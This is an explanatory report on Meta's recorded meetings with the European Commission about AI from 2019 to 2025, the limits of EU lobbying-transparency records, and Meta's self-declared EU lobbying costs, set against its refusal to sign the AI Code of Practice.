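# Meta's meetings with the European Commission on AI, its declared lobbying costs and its refusal to sign the AI Code of Practice

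## How the EU records lobbying meetings, and what the records leave out

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and trains its own large AI models, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The Code, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary and sets out one way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's AI law. By then Meta had been meeting the European Commission, the EU's executive, about AI for years. Most of what outsiders know about those conversations comes from the Commission's own records, which it makes under rules that changed at the start of 2025.

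The law took shape over the same years:

- February 2020: the Commission publishes a White Paper on AI, a discussion document that floats the idea of binding rules.
- April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- December 2023: negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reach a political deal on the text.
- August 2024: the Act enters into force, with its provisions applying in stages.
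- 2 August 2025: duties begin for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that others can build into their products.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains the power to enforce those duties.

GPAI providers had obligations for a year before the Commission could investigate them, order fixes or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta turned down the Code weeks before those obligations began and more than a year before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission now has these powers through its AI Office, which also organised the drafting of the Code. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

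### From a meeting to a public entry

The Transparency Register is a public database in which organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare who they are, what they want and what they spend. Registration is voluntary, according to the Register's *Guidelines*, but Commissioners and the members of their cabinets (their private offices of political advisers) may meet only registered lobbyists. A corporate group registers once, on behalf of all its subsidiaries. It supplies its own data and is responsible for their accuracy, although the Register's secretariat screens new applications and can remove registrants who break the code of conduct.

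After the meeting, the official must publish information about it. Meta's contacts on AI fall under two sets of rules, because the Commission replaced its 2014 decisions in December 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 25 November 2014 on the publication of information* (2014) covered Commissioners and their cabinets, and a second decision of the same date covered Directors-General, the civil servants who head the Commission's departments. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) now governs Commissioners and cabinets, and *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) governs managers in the departments.

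| | December 2014 to December 2024 | Since 1 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials covered | Commissioners, cabinet members, Directors-General | The same, plus all other managers down to Head of Unit |
| Type of meeting | Bilateral meetings on EU policy, with exemptions | Any arranged meeting on EU policy, with exemptions |
| Public entry | Date, place, official, organisation, subject | Date, place, official, organisation, subject |
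| Minutes | No duty to take or publish them | Main points, positions expressed and any conclusions |
| Deadline | Two weeks after the meeting | Two weeks, for the entry and the minutes alike |
| Names of the lobbyists present | Only with their consent | Not published |

All the newly covered managers may also meet only registered lobbyists. Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, put the number of officials covered at about 400 before the change and more than 1,500 after it. Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access*, counted 5,813 published meetings between the start of the new Commission in December 2024 and early April 2025, against 2,183 over a similar period of the previous one. Of the newer meetings, 492 mentioned digital policy, which includes the AI Act. Some of the increase may be ordinary extra lobbying of a new Commission, and the count treats one meeting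 with five organisations as five meetings. Still, the size of the increase suggests that a great deal of lobbying used to take place with officials one or two levels below those who had to report it.

While the Commission was proposing the AI Act and seeing it through negotiation, its directors and heads of unit had no duty to publish their lobbying meetings, even though they work much more closely on the text than a Commissioner does. The official entries for those years can therefore show Meta's meetings at the top of the Commission, but not how many it had with lower-level officials.

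The older entries also don't record what anyone said. In 2019 EUobserver reported that the staff of Věra Jourová, then the justice commissioner, had taken no minutes of her meetings with Facebook and Google. Jourová said they should have. The Commission's Secretary-General recommended concise minutes in a January 2021 note, but the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that this was internal advice and not a legal duty.

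That reply came in a case about 15 meetings for which a journalist had found no minutes. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's record keeping in relation to meetings*, of November 2024, reports that two of the meetings had never taken place, six had minutes and seven did not. For those seven, the Commission argued that preparatory papers already covered the same material, or that the visitors had merely presented positions set out in other documents. The Ombudsman found this credible and closed the case. She also noted that the Commission had released documents on more than 100 other meetings to the same journalist, so missing minutes seem to be the exception. But a briefing written before a meeting is a poor guide to what a company said in it, and for some meetings before 2025 it may be the best record available.

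### The people in the room

Each public entry names the organisation but not the people it sent, unless the lobbyist is self-employed. Article 7 of Decision 2024/3081 bars the Commission from publishing the personal data of individuals who attend on an organisation's behalf, and Article 8 of the companion decision does the same for meetings with managers. The 2014 rules let the Commission name a lobbyist who had clearly agreed to it, but the new decisions dropped that option.

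A dispute over the Tony Blair Institute, the policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, shows how firmly the Commission holds to this. On 19 June 2024, representatives of the institute met two members of the cabinet of Olivér Várhelyi, the Hungarian Commissioner. A journalist requested documents under Regulation 1049/2001, which covers public access to papers held by EU institutions, to find out whether a particular representative, a public figure who had once held office, had been there. The Commission released most of the meeting report and an email, and eventually the names of its own staff, but blacked out the visitors' names. It would neither confirm nor deny that the public figure had attended.

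The Commission based its refusal on a two-part test in the EU's data protection rules, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to disclose personal data*. Anyone who asks for a name must first show that they need it for a specific purpose in the public interest. If disclosure might harm the named person's legitimate interests, the Commission must then weigh the competing interests. It thought the journalist had failed to show the need. It added that the visitors had not publicised their own attendance, and that naming them could intrude on their privacy and bring them unwanted contacts. The Commission argued that even a well-known person who works for a private body does not act in a public capacity, and so is not subject to the greater openness it applies to ministers or members of parliament.

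On 18 February 2025 the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found the Commission's view of the journalist's case reasonable. She wrote that the person was already publicly known to work for the institute, so whether he or she attended this particular meeting was "irrelevant". That is hard to accept as a general rule, because whom an organisation sends can indicate how much a meeting matters to it, and a former office-holder may get a hearing that a junior policy officer would not. O'Reilly did suggest that the Commission ask lobbyists whether they consent to disclosure whenever someone specifically requests their names.

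The Commission refused in a letter dated 10 July 2025, the day the Code came out. The Ombudsman's office published the letter as *Follow up reply by the European Commission to the suggestion for improvement* (2025). The Commission argued that its new decisions had settled what the public needs to know, and that asking individuals for consent would be incompatible with those decisions. It also objected to the wording, because it uses "interest representative" to mean the registered organisation, which cannot consent to the release of somebody's personal data. The Commission treats whatever people say in a meeting as the organisation's view.

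According to the letter, the Commission still judges requests for minutes taken before the new decisions applied case by case, under the two-part test, and may consider asking the person named for consent. This older procedure applies to the redaction of the name of Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs until January 2025. The ban binds only the Commission, so it doesn't stop a company from announcing whom it sent.

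### Meetings that leave no trace, or a faint one

The 2025 rules do not cover staff below Head of Unit, so neither decision requires an entry when a Meta employee meets an ordinary policy officer in the AI Office. Both decisions also exempt chance encounters, private or social meetings, certain kinds of legal advice, and meetings that form part of an administrative procedure. The last exemption matters to Meta because it has faced Commission proceedings under competition law and under the EU's rules for online platforms.

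The exemption most open to abuse covers meetings at which organisations answer a direct and specific request from the Commission for facts, data or expertise. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what it can hide. On 6 February 2025 the Commission held a closed roundtable on relaxing corporate sustainability rules, with 110 organisations on its list of participants, 12 of which were not on the Transparency Register. The Commission published no agenda, participant list or minutes. Transparency International EU, the anti-corruption group behind the study, got the list 17 months later, after a second-stage access request. The roundtable was not about AI, but the exemption applies to every subject and could plausibly cover a session at which the Commission asked AI companies how their models work.

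Some meetings are missing from the public record with no obvious exemption to explain why. *Commission failed to meet transparency rules in secret EU-US talks* (Batista Cabanas, 2026) describes a March 2025 call about methane rules between senior energy officials, gas companies and the US Chamber of Commerce. Registered lobbyists took part, but the call never appeared in the record, and the Commission did not comment. Late entries are a milder problem. Kergueno and colleagues warn that officials can publish meetings retroactively, so counts for the same period may differ if researchers downloaded the data on different days. An empty search result is therefore weak evidence that no meeting took place.

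Published minutes may contain very little. In June 2025 the investigative outlet Follow the Money examined minutes the Commission had published under the new rules. According to a summary by the transparency campaigners at The Good Lobby (2025), it found high-profile meetings reduced to phrases such as "current affairs" or to a 25-word paragraph. One example was a meeting between the Commission's vice-president Teresa Ribera and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. Fuller confidential minutes existed, but the Commission released them only on request and with heavy redactions. Alberto Alemanno, a law professor quoted in the summary, concluded that the real purpose of publishing minutes was to entrench secrecy. Short minutes cannot establish a motive, but they show the weakness of a rule that requires the main points of a meeting without setting a standard for how fully to report them.

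In *Comprehensive notes from recent meetings with industry lobbyists*, Hoedeman (2025), who works for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, asked for any fuller notes of four meetings that the cabinet of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis had held with business groups that spring. The published minutes ran to between 21 and 39 words each. The Commission is supposed to answer such requests within 15 working days, with one possible extension. Four months later Hoedeman was still waiting, and he received a reply only after threatening to complain to the Ombudsman. On a single day that May, the Ombudsman had opened at least four cases about late answers to other requests on meetings listed in the Register, grouped under the title *The failure by the European Commission to take a final decision* (2025).

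The records also contain errors, one of which involves Meta. On 16 December 2025 Fanta (2025), a journalist at Follow the Money, requested the documents on a meeting of 6 November 2025 between Meta and two members of the cabinet of Raffaele Fitto, another Commission vice-president. He said the official entry listed the visitor as REC Solar EMEA GmbH, a solar company. The claim rests on his letter, though the letter is specific about the date and the officials. If he is right, a search of the record for Meta would have missed the meeting, and a count of the solar company's meetings would have wrongly included it.

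### Two databases, one source

Most people who study these records use one of two free databases instead of the Commission's own web pages. Both make it far easier to look up a single company. LobbyFacts, run by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, sorts the Commission's meetings by organisation and archives Register entries back to 2012, including old declarations that have disappeared from the Register's own website. Integrity Watch EU, which Transparency International EU launched in 2014, combines the meeting records with Register data and updates them daily.

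Neither LobbyFacts nor Integrity Watch EU gathers its own evidence about who met whom. LobbyFacts calls its data a replica of the official sources, inaccuracies included. Integrity Watch EU describes its data as "entirely self-reported" and asks users to check their findings against the institutions' websites. If both show the same number of Meta meetings, that suggests they copied the official record correctly, but not that the record is complete. An entry filed under the wrong company will normally be wrong in both. Independent confirmation has to come from a document released on request, a participant's account, or a statement by the company itself.

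## Meta's recorded meetings with the Commission on AI, 2019 to 2025

Two people led Meta's dealings with governments while the EU negotiated the AI Act and prepared the Code. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, joined the company in 2018 and became its president of global affairs. Oreskovic (2025), in *Meta’s powerful policy boss Nick Clegg is out*, reported on 2 January 2025 that Clegg was leaving and that Joel Kaplan would succeed him. Kaplan joined the company in 2011 and was previously a deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House, according to *Joel Kaplan*, a profile on Meta's website. Clegg was therefore in charge for nearly all the years when the Act took shape, and Kaplan had been in charge for only six months when Meta refused the Code.

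LobbyFacts' *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries*, archived on 11 May 2024, lists 222 high-level meetings since November 2014. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published a newer count of 235 in February 2025. *Big tech, banking, energy* (Soler, 2025) reported that this made Meta fifth among all organisations, behind BusinessEurope (467), Google (381), Airbus (318) and the European carmakers' association (241). Totals that include 2025 are not comparable with these, because the 2025 rules cover many more officials. Kergueno notes that the Commission has also stopped sorting meetings by topic, so anyone looking for meetings on AI has to search the subject lines.

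### Eleven meetings that mention AI

Between January 2019 and May 2024, eleven of Meta's meetings with the Commission had AI in the subject line. Many also covered the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with illegal content and other risks on online platforms, or the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors and users.

| Date | Commission side | Subject as published | Stage of the AI Act |
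|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2019 | Roberto Viola, Director-General for digital policy | "Future of regulation - Digital policy challenges in Europe - AI …" | Nine months before the White Paper |
| 3 December 2019 | Anthony Whelan, cabinet of President Ursula von der Leyen | "advertising, data, artificial intelligence, illegal content & disinformation" | Eleven weeks before the White Paper |
| 11 October 2021 | Maurits-Jan Prinz, cabinet of Commissioner Thierry Breton | "Artificial Intelligence research in Europe (with Facebook France)" | Nearly six months after the proposal |
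| 7 June 2022 | Werner Stengg, cabinet of Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager | "DSA, DMA, AI, Financing of telecom networks" | Parliament and member states preparing their positions |
| 6 June 2023 | Prinz, Valère Moutarlier and Eleonora Ocello, Breton's cabinet | "DMA, AI" | Month of Parliament's vote on its draft |
| 7 June 2023 | Stengg and Liliane Giardino-Karlinger, Vestager's cabinet | "Digital Market Act, Artificial Intelligence" | Month of Parliament's vote on its draft |
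| 23 June 2023 | Breton | "DMA, DSA, AI" | Final negotiations |
| 23 October 2023 | Vice-President Věra Jourová | "Disinformation, Political ads, Artificial intelligence" | Final negotiations |
| 30 November 2023 | Whelan | "on AI" | About a week before the political deal |
| 1 December 2023 | Stengg, now listed under Jourová's cabinet | "Artificial intelligence act" | About a week before the political deal |
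| 16 January 2024 | Jourová and two of her advisers | "Disinformation, Artificial Intelligence, DSA, European Parliament elections 2024" | After the deal, before formal adoption |

Only the entry for 1 December 2023 mentions the AI Act. The meeting a day earlier with von der Leyen's adviser was probably about the Act too, given the date, but the Commission described it only as "on AI". At most of the other meetings, AI was on the agenda alongside platform rules or disinformation, and a list of four topics doesn't show how much time was spent on each. The October 2021 meeting was about research and may have had little to do with regulation.

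Seven of the eleven meetings fall between June 2023 and January 2024. The European Parliament approved its draft of the law in June 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and OpenAI CEOs Back EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*, and then had to agree a common text with the member states. Meta trains large models, so its interest in talking to the Commission then is unsurprising. But the dates do not show what Meta asked for or whether the Commission acted on it. Although the Commission took part in the talks on the common text, by late 2023 Parliament and the member states had the final say. Even Kergueno, a campaigner who wants lobbying rules tightened, says that "access does not equal legislative impact."

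None of Meta's high-level meetings between December 2019 and October 2021 has AI in its subject line, although the Commission published its White Paper and wrote its proposal for the AI Act in those 22 months. The company may have left AI to its trade associations, or dealt mainly with lower-level officials, whose meetings were not published. AI may also have come up in meetings with vaguer subject lines.

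### One visit, eight entries

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, came to Brussels during that gap, on 17 February 2020. He met Jourová, Vestager and Breton two days before the Commission presented the White Paper, according to Agence Europe. LobbyFacts has eight entries on that day for Facebook, as the company was then called, but none mentions AI.

The eight entries probably record five meetings, because four of them seem to describe the same dinner. Two are identical records of Viola discussing the "Future of technology & society". Advisers to Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner, and Ylva Johansson, the home affairs commissioner, have entries under nearly the same title, and the one for Reynders's adviser describes a dinner discussion with Facebook and other participants. The other four entries record separate meetings with Jourová, Vestager, Breton and Reynders,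 on subjects that range from media freedom to "Digital policy". A search for "AI" would find none of the eight, although the conversation about digital policy with Vestager, two days before her AI White Paper, very likely touched on it.

LobbyFacts lists every meeting between Viola and the company from February 2019 to September 2022 twice, with the same date, place and subject. There are six such pairs, including the AI meeting of 20 May 2019, so the total of 222 is at least six too high if the pairs are duplicates. Preparatory meetings also inflate the total. For example, it includes both a "Preparatory meeting for WEF 2024" that one of Jourová's advisers held with Meta on 15 January 2024 and Jourová's own meeting with the company the next day in Davos, where the World Economic Forum (WEF) holds its annual meeting.

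### When Clegg's name appears

Clegg appears in two of the published entries, and neither meeting was about AI. On 17 May 2021 he had a call with Johansson about Facebook's approach to security and safety. On 7 December 2022 an adviser to Frans Timmermans, the commissioner for the Green Deal, attended a round table called "Exploring the metaverse with Nick Clegg". The Transatlantic Policy Network (TPN), which Meta lists among the bodies it belongs to or sponsors, organised the round table. One of Reynders's advisers attended a metaverse presentation the same day, very likely the same event, but that entry does not mention Clegg.

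Clegg's name appears in these two entries because whoever typed the subject line happened to include it. A June 2022 entry names Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, for the same reason. The absence of Clegg's name from the other entries is therefore no evidence that he missed those meetings.

The journalist Fanta (2022), who then worked for the German news site netzpolitik.org, tried to confirm who had represented Meta at another meeting. Breton and one of his advisers had met Meta in Brussels on 19 May 2022 to discuss "Content moderation and compliance with digital regulations", according to the entry. At the end of that month Fanta asked for all the documents about the meeting. The Commission extended its deadline once and replied on 15 July in a letter from Viola. It had blacked out the name of Meta's representative in two documents and long passages of a third. It said the passages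 contained sensitive information about disinformation in Ukraine, that disclosing them could harm Meta's commercial interests, and that decisions on the DSA and DMA were still under way.

Fanta appealed within days. He wrote that he could deduce from Clegg's Twitter account that Clegg was the person at the meeting, and that disclosing the professional conduct of such a prominent man could hardly infringe his privacy. He asked whether the Commission had tried to contact Clegg and argued that, if not, it should do so and release the name unless Clegg specifically objected. He relied on *Bavarian Lager*, a case in which the Commission had withheld the names of five people at a meeting after two refused consent and it failed to reach the other three. The precedent was little help to him, because the Court of Justice ruled for the Commission in 2010, finding that the applicant had not shown a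 need for the names.

His case was stronger for the passages about the DSA and DMA. The EU institutions had by then reached political agreement on both laws, so the Commission could not easily argue that disclosure would interfere with an ongoing decision.

The Commission was due to rule on the appeal by 12 August 2022. It moved the deadline to 5 September, but wrote that day that it had not finished its internal consultations. It set no new deadline. Fanta asked for news nearly three months later, and again three months after that. Both times the Commission apologised and said it was still working on the case.

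Fanta's deduction that Clegg attended is reasonable, since Clegg had no obvious reason to advertise a meeting he had not attended, but Fanta's letter does not quote the post on which the deduction rests. Even if Fanta is right, the meeting is not evidence that Clegg lobbied the Commission on AI, because neither the published subject nor the Commission's reasons for the redactions, as Fanta recounts them, mention AI.

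### Who attended the AI meetings

Breton's meeting of 23 June 2023 is the best documented of the eleven in the table, because he talked to reporters afterwards. He met Zuckerberg at Meta's headquarters in California, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail (2023). Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg, Altman Offer Support for EU Regulation of AI* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) quotes Breton as saying the two were "aligned" on the EU's approach to AI. He said they agreed on rules that get stricter as the risk of a use rises, and on measures such as watermarking. This is one participant's account of a private conversation, and Breton had good reason to present the head of Meta as a supporter of his law.

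Clegg also commented on the talks. Gulf News' *Zuckerberg, Altman offer support for EU regulation of AI*, a longer version of the Bloomberg report, reports that he backed the aims of the AI Pact, the Commission's plan for companies to make voluntary commitments before the Act applied. He added that Meta needed "to study the details", and tweeted that the conversation had been "constructive". These comments do not show that he was at the meeting, since a company's policy chief would be expected to comment on his boss's meeting with a commissioner even if he had not attended.

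Zuckerberg had apparently met Vestager four days earlier, on 19 June. In *Zuckerberg Meta Meeting*, Stolton (2023) asked the Commission the next day for the papers on that meeting. The table omits the meeting because its published subject was the DMA alone. Both commissioners' cabinets had discussed the DMA and AI with Meta on 6 and 7 June, perhaps to prepare for Zuckerberg's meetings. If so, three of that month's AI entries belong to one round of talks.

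Clegg may well have attended the Davos meeting of 16 January 2024, but nobody has documented it. He was Meta's most senior policy person in town, and an Associated Press caption in the Clarke County Tribune places him on a stage at the World Economic Forum on 18 January, two days after Jourová met the company there. For the other nine meetings, no press report or official's post has surfaced that identifies anyone from Meta. Zuckerberg is therefore the only Meta representative whose presence at any of the eleven meetings is on record.

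### Clegg's email and the meeting that McGrath declined

The clearest evidence of what Clegg told the Commission about AI is an email he sent on 20 December 2024 to Henna Virkkunen, the new commissioner in charge of digital policy. He wrote of a "growing disconnect" between European leaders' hopes that AI would strengthen their economies and regulators' slow approach. He also blamed the EU's "regulatory delays" for Europeans getting AI technology much later than people elsewhere.

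*The European Commission does not want you to read this article*, published in The Irish Times, describes the year it took to get this email released. The newspaper had asked for Virkkunen's correspondence with Meta, Google and Amazon. Viola refused on 6 May 2025, arguing that the letters contained the companies' positions and views and that releasing them could "undermine their commercial interests". By that reasoning the Commission could withhold almost any lobbying letter, since the purpose of such letters is to state a position. The Commission reversed the refusal on appeal. The correspondence it released was fairly mild. Google's head of global affairs was eager to talk about the DSA and DMA, and Amazon hoped to contribute to Europe's "competitiveness and AI development". Of the passages the newspaper published, Clegg's were the most critical. His email would not have appeared in the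 meeting records, because the duty to publish covers meetings but not correspondence.

A month later he made a similar case in public, on a panel in Davos with Virkkunen. He said Europe could not hope to catch up in building the most capable general models and should concentrate on putting AI to use, according to *EU should focus on leapfrogging US in AI deployment* (Hersey, 2025).

Clegg also wanted to meet Michael McGrath, the new commissioner for justice and consumer protection, whose brief includes the EU's data protection rules. The Irish Times' *Ireland’s EU commissioner snubs offer to meet top Meta executive* describes the correspondence. On 12 December 2024 Meta proposed a meeting for 4 February to discuss European competitiveness and how the enforcement of data protection rules affected innovation. It wrote again on 7 January, and on 14 January, after Clegg's departure had become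 public, it added that Kaplan could join them. It made its final request a week later.

The released papers contain no written reply. McGrath's spokeswoman cited scheduling reasons, but his office had told TikTok's chief executive and Google's head of global affairs that he would be available to meet them. In late January, senior Meta lobbyists met McGrath's head of cabinet, Fiona Knab-Lunny, instead. According to the minutes, they asked for a "consistent and clear regulatory framework" in the EU, which could refer to AI, data protection, consumer law or all three.

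### What the 2025 records add

The newly published minutes have done little to clarify whether AI came up in Meta's 2025 meetings. In May, Hoedeman requested the documents on two meetings between the company and McGrath's cabinet, but he was still waiting for them in late November. The listed subjects were European competitiveness and "strategic priorities for 2025" on 29 January, presumably the meeting with Knab-Lunny, and "policy priorities" on 14 March. Neither entry mentions AI, though McGrath's cabinet did list AI as a subject when it met IBM, also on 29 January.

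Zuckerberg met Virkkunen in the United States in May 2025, two months before the Code came out. *Zuckerberg meets Virkunnen* (2025), a newsletter by Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, gives the date as 15 May. The next day, according to Pigman's *EU tech chief urges US cooperation as key decisions near* (2025), Virkkunen told AFP that closer cooperation on regulation would benefit the big technology companies. She was speaking after meetings with several chief executives, so the remark doesn't establish that she and Zuckerberg discussed AI or the Code. Runci requested the papers on the whole trip in *Virkkunen May US Trip with US Tech leaders and officials* (2025), and the Commission released a set of them after missing its extended deadline.

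Meta was also due to meet Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, on 19 September 2025. Fanta (2026) requested the documents on the meeting and received, among other files, one titled "Meeting cancelled at Commissioner level" and a separate set of minutes. Šefčovič's staff seem to have held the meeting without him. No file title mentions AI, so there is no good reason to count the meeting as one on AI.

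Other contacts that autumn are just as hard to classify. Besides the meeting of 6 November that Fanta found under a solar company's name, Meta met an adviser to Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, on 7 November. The Commission released the minutes in response to a request, *Meeting between Roswall cabinet and Meta on 7/11/2025* (Fanta, 2025). The title of the minutes also names EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that makes smart glasses with Meta, so the subject may have been the hardware. The Commission refused to release minutes of meetings held as part of its DMA investigation of Meta, because that investigation was still open, and the European Ombudsman took up a complaint about the refusal.

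### Kaplan

No public document shows Kaplan meeting a Commission official. But on 4 February 2025, the date Meta had offered McGrath, he was in Brussels criticising the draft Code at a Meta event, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025). Later that month he attended the Munich Security Conference and met "a number of global policymakers", according to Meta's *Joel Kaplan at the Munich Security Conference* (2025). The politicians Meta named as his fellow panellists, none of whom worked for the Commission, were the prime minister of Luxembourg, a German junior minister and Manfred Weber, who leads the centre-right group in the European Parliament.

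His best-documented approach to a European official in those weeks was a letter on 18 February to Paschal Donohoe, Ireland's finance minister, described in The Irish Times' *Meta warned Government of ‘unsustainable’ operating environment for tech companies in EU* (2025). Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin and has pressed the Irish government to argue for looser EU technology rules. Meta also held more meetings in the European Parliament than any other technology company in the first half of 2025, according to campaign groups cited in MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

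The official entries do not show whether Kaplan met the Commission, because he took over in the same month that the ban on publishing lobbyists' names began to apply.

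## What Meta declares that it spends on EU lobbying

Meta declares higher EU lobbying costs than any other company, at €10 million or more a year. The figure comes from *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), which LobbyControl wrote with Corporate Europe Observatory using data from 11 May 2026. The amount is Meta's own estimate and covers all its EU lobbying, so the share spent on AI is unknown.

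### How a company arrives at its figure

The Transparency Register's guidelines tell companies to add up these costs:

- pay and benefits for staff, in proportion to the time they spend lobbying
- office and administrative costs, in the same proportion
- campaigns, advertising, events and publications
- travel and fees for attending meetings and events
- consultants and other outside firms
- membership fees for trade associations and similar bodies, in proportion to how much of their work is lobbying
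- any other related costs

Lobbying here includes meetings, position papers, commissioned research and public campaigns that aim to influence EU policy. It excludes legal advice on complying with existing law and submissions in administrative proceedings, such as competition cases. The total therefore leaves out what Meta pays lawyers to defend it against the Commission.

The company then picks one of the cost bands set by the EU institutions' 2021 agreement on the Register. The bands are €500,000 wide between €3 million and €7 million, and €1 million wide between €7 million and €10 million. A single open-ended band covers everything from €10 million up, so a company that spends €10 million makes the same declaration as one that spends €30 million. Registrants can also give an exact sum, as the chemical industry association CEFIC does (€12.29 million), but Meta did not do so in its entry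 for 2023.

The German parliament's lobbying register uses much narrower cost bands. The Bundestag's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026), the entry for Meta's German subsidiary, lists lobbying costs of between €1,450,001 and €1,460,000 for 2025.

The EU figure covers the last financial year for which the company has closed its accounts. Companies must update their entries every 12 months, but not all on the same date, so a figure can be well over a year old when somebody quotes it. News reports often confuse the year of the data with the year of the spending. Pisonero Hernández (2026), in *Tech giants top lobbying spending*, wrote that large technology companies had spent €73 million "in 2026", although the data came from May of that year and covered earlier years.

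Nobody outside the company routinely audits the estimate. The Register's secretariat can ask to see the calculation, which the company must keep but need not publish. Anyone can file a complaint within a year of a suspected breach if they have evidence. A company accused mainly of inaccuracy can end the case by correcting its entry within 20 working days. The secretariat cannot impose fines. Its harshest penalty is to remove a company from the Register and bar it from returning for up to two years.

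Complaints sometimes lead to corrections. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported a batch of suspicious entries, and the secretariat's investigation led to changes worth €47.7 million. The secretariat found that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported their costs, but the upward corrections totalled only €2.45 million. The rest were reductions and deleted entries, so by value most of the errors were overstatements. The groups' 2026 report gives new examples of declarations that look too low to them, including those of Danone, KLM and the arms manufacturer Leonardo, but not Meta's.

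### Meta's declarations since 2019

Meta's declared lobbying costs have more than doubled since the year before the Commission's White Paper on AI. The first row of the table follows from LobbyControl's calculation that these costs rose by €5.75 million between May 2020 and May 2026. The next two rows come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023).

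| Date of the data or study | Declared by Meta | Financial year |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | From €4.25 million | Probably 2019 |
| 2021 | From €5.5 million | Probably 2020 |
| September 2023 | From €8 million | Probably 2022 |
| May 2024 | €9,000,000 to €9,999,999 | 2023 |
| October 2025 | €10 million or more | Probably 2024 |
| May 2026 | €10 million or more | 2024 or 2025 |

Only the May 2024 figure comes with its financial year. Meta had entered its 2023 costs by 11 May 2024, which suggests that it updates its entry in the first months of the year. The financial years given for the other figures assume that it does so every year. The groups' studies appeared every two years and skip the 2021 financial year.

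The amounts are the lower ends of bands, so the changes between them are approximate. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, reported that Meta had increased its budget by €2 million since 2023. That figure comes from comparing a band of €8 million to €9 million with one that has no upper limit, so the true increase could be little more than €1 million or much more than €2 million.

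Meta's declarations also can't be used to measure any extra lobbying against the Code, because the band it declares, €10 million or more, has no upper limit. If its lobbying costs had doubled in 2025, it would still have declared the same band.

### The 2023 declaration in detail

The entry for 2023 is the last one with an upper limit, and LobbyFacts archived it in full. Meta declared 41 people who lobbied the EU, most of them part-time. The Register converts them into full-time posts by multiplying the number of people in each group by the share of working time they spend lobbying.

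| Share of working time | People | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10.00 |
| 75% | 3 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 12 | 3.00 |
| 10% | 12 | 1.20 |
| Total | 41 | 18.45 |

According to a note in the entry, the staff figures are from Meta's 2022 fiscal year, so they may be a year older than the costs. The same note states that Meta leaves out employees who spend 5 percent or less of their time on lobbying. Under the Register's guidelines, companies should include everyone involved, with no minimum. They can also round to the nearest of the five percentages on the form, which may be how Meta justifies counting these employees as zero.

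Leaving out staff who fall below the threshold probably has little effect on the number of full-time posts, because 20 people who each spend 5 percent of their time on lobbying add up to one post. The effect on costs could be larger, since a highly paid executive who meets commissioners a few times a year may well fall below the threshold.

Meta also named 14 outside firms, or 13 if two companies called Utopia Lab count as one. It paid Trilligent Belgium the most, between €400,000 and €499,999. Flint Europe and Fourtold Belgium each received between €200,000 and €299,999. The list includes one law firm, White & Case, but only its lobbying fees count. The ranges for all the firms add up to between about €1.17 million and €1.86 million.

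Under the Register's rules, the €9 million to €10 million already includes these fees, which make up between 12 and 21 percent of it. Adding the fees to that figure, or adding the matching income the consultancies declare in their own entries, would count the same money twice.

Between €7.1 million and €8.8 million is left for staff, offices, campaigns, events and memberships, with no breakdown. That is roughly €390,000 to €480,000 for each of the 18.45 full-time posts. This would be high even for well-paid lobbyists, so a good part of the money may have gone on campaigns and fees.

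Meta listed 58 memberships and sponsorships for 2023. They include BusinessEurope, DigitalEurope, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), many national business groups, and think tanks such as Bruegel and the Centre for European Policy Studies. Meta's declared total should include the lobbying share of what it pays these organisations, but not what they spend from other members' money. BusinessEurope now declares lobbying costs of at least €6 million.

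Think tanks' lobbying spending is harder to assess, because registrants that say they do not represent commercial interests declare a total budget instead of lobbying costs. There is no sound way to add Meta's share of spending by think tanks and trade associations to its own figure. But a trade association's work on AI can serve Meta's interests while others pay most of the cost.

### The October 2025 study

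The €10 million figure became widely known through a study that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published on 29 October 2025. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on EU policy and want a legally binding register with penalties for false declarations. Large figures help their case, but they use the companies' own declarations, and their method tends to produce low totals. Corporate Europe Observatory explained in 2023 that they take the lower end of each band, except the one below €10,000, where they use the middle. Kroet asked Meta for comment, but her article doesn't include a reply.

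The study put the whole technology sector's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021, according to Stieffatre (2025), in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. The ten biggest spenders account for €49 million of this, up from €40 million in 2023. They therefore contributed €9 million of the €38 million increase since 2023, and the rest came from smaller spenders and newcomers.

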